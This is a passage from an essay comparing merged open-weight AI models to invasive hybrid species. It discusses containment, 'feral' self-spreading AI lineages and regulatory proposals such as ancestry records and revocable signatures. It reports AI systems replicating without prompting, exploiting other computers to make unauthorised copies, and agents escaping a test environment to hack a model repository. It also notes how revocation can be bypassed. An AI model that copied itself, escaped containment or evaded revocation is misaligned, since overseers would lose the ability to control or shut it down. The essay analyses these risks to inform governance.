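The comparison with invasive hybrids is weakest on reproduction. Africanized honeybees bred and spread without human help, despite efforts to stop them. A merged model is a file that does nothing until someone runs it and normally spreads only when someone copies it. Repositories, redistributors and users all make choices that affect its spread, so there are more places to intervene than there were with the bees.

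Merged models are harder to contain than hybrid animals in other ways. A hybrid animal's offspring inherit a new mixture of its genes, so a successful combination can break up in later generations, but people can copy a successful merge exactly, as often as they like. They can also combine a dozen parent models in minutes, while an animal breeder would need several generations of crosses to combine traits from twelve lineages. Cold winters stopped the bees, but a model can run wherever there is a suitable computer. Unlike an extinct population of bees, a deleted model can be restored from one saved copy.

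Exact copying can make it harder to evade control, because defenders who learn to recognise one merged model can recognise all its copies, and the copies don't adapt unless someone changes them. A lineage needs variation to get around new defences, but adding variation by merging can damage the lineage, as when Gilestro's lineages collapsed under compulsory merging.

Ancestry might also limit how dangerous a feral lineage becomes. A commenter on *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* pointed out that AI could become feral but not wild, because it descends from systems that people bred. The commenter noted that feral dogs still wag their tails and have many of the traits that people selected in their ancestors. A self-spreading lineage of AI models might likewise keep some of its original docility, though it would have much less to keep if it descended from an uncensored merge.

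### When AI systems do the merging

Merged models would resemble invasive hybrids more closely if AI agents took over the work people now do. Agents would have to choose the parents, merge them, test the result, find a computer to run it on and replace any copies that people removed. Software already does some of this. Automerger picked random pairs of leading models and merged them, and AI models ran Gilestro's merging experiments. But people started both projects and could stop them.

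Merging would be one of the easier steps for such an agent. It could merge two public models with only their files and an ordinary processor, whereas improving a model by training would require data and usually GPUs. Running and testing a large merged model would still take much more computing power than merging, and an agent that skipped the tests would produce many bad merges.

There is more evidence that AI systems can copy themselves. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which systems replicated without explicit prompting, and one from 2026 in which they exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies. Self-copying is the main ability that merged models lack compared with hybrids. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that copying alone isn't evolution, which also requires the copies to vary, inherit the differences and compete over generations.

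A reader's comment on *What Does AI Want?* describes an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face. It doesn't suggest that the agents changed or uploaded any models, but agents that could break into a model repository might be able to do both. People who trusted the repository could then spread the altered models.

*Evolvable AI* proposes restricting replication and changing selection pressures so that they work against deception and loss of control. Rana and Singh want regulators to turn such ideas into tests. The tests would check whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its changes are heritable, and whether it can reach outside tools such as browsers and cloud computing. They would also identify what produces variation and what selects among the variants.

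Open-weight models already meet three of these conditions as a population. Their weights are heritable, fine-tuning and merging produce variation, and users select among the results through downloads and benchmarks. A merged model cannot copy itself or use outside tools on its own, but software that turns it into an agent could let it do both.

Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to record the ancestry of their systems, including any merges. They would also forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and require signed versions that developers can revoke. Limits on autonomy make more sense for merges than limits on training compute, because merging uses so little compute. But revocation would work only on computers that check the signature, and someone who has downloaded the weights can run them without checking.
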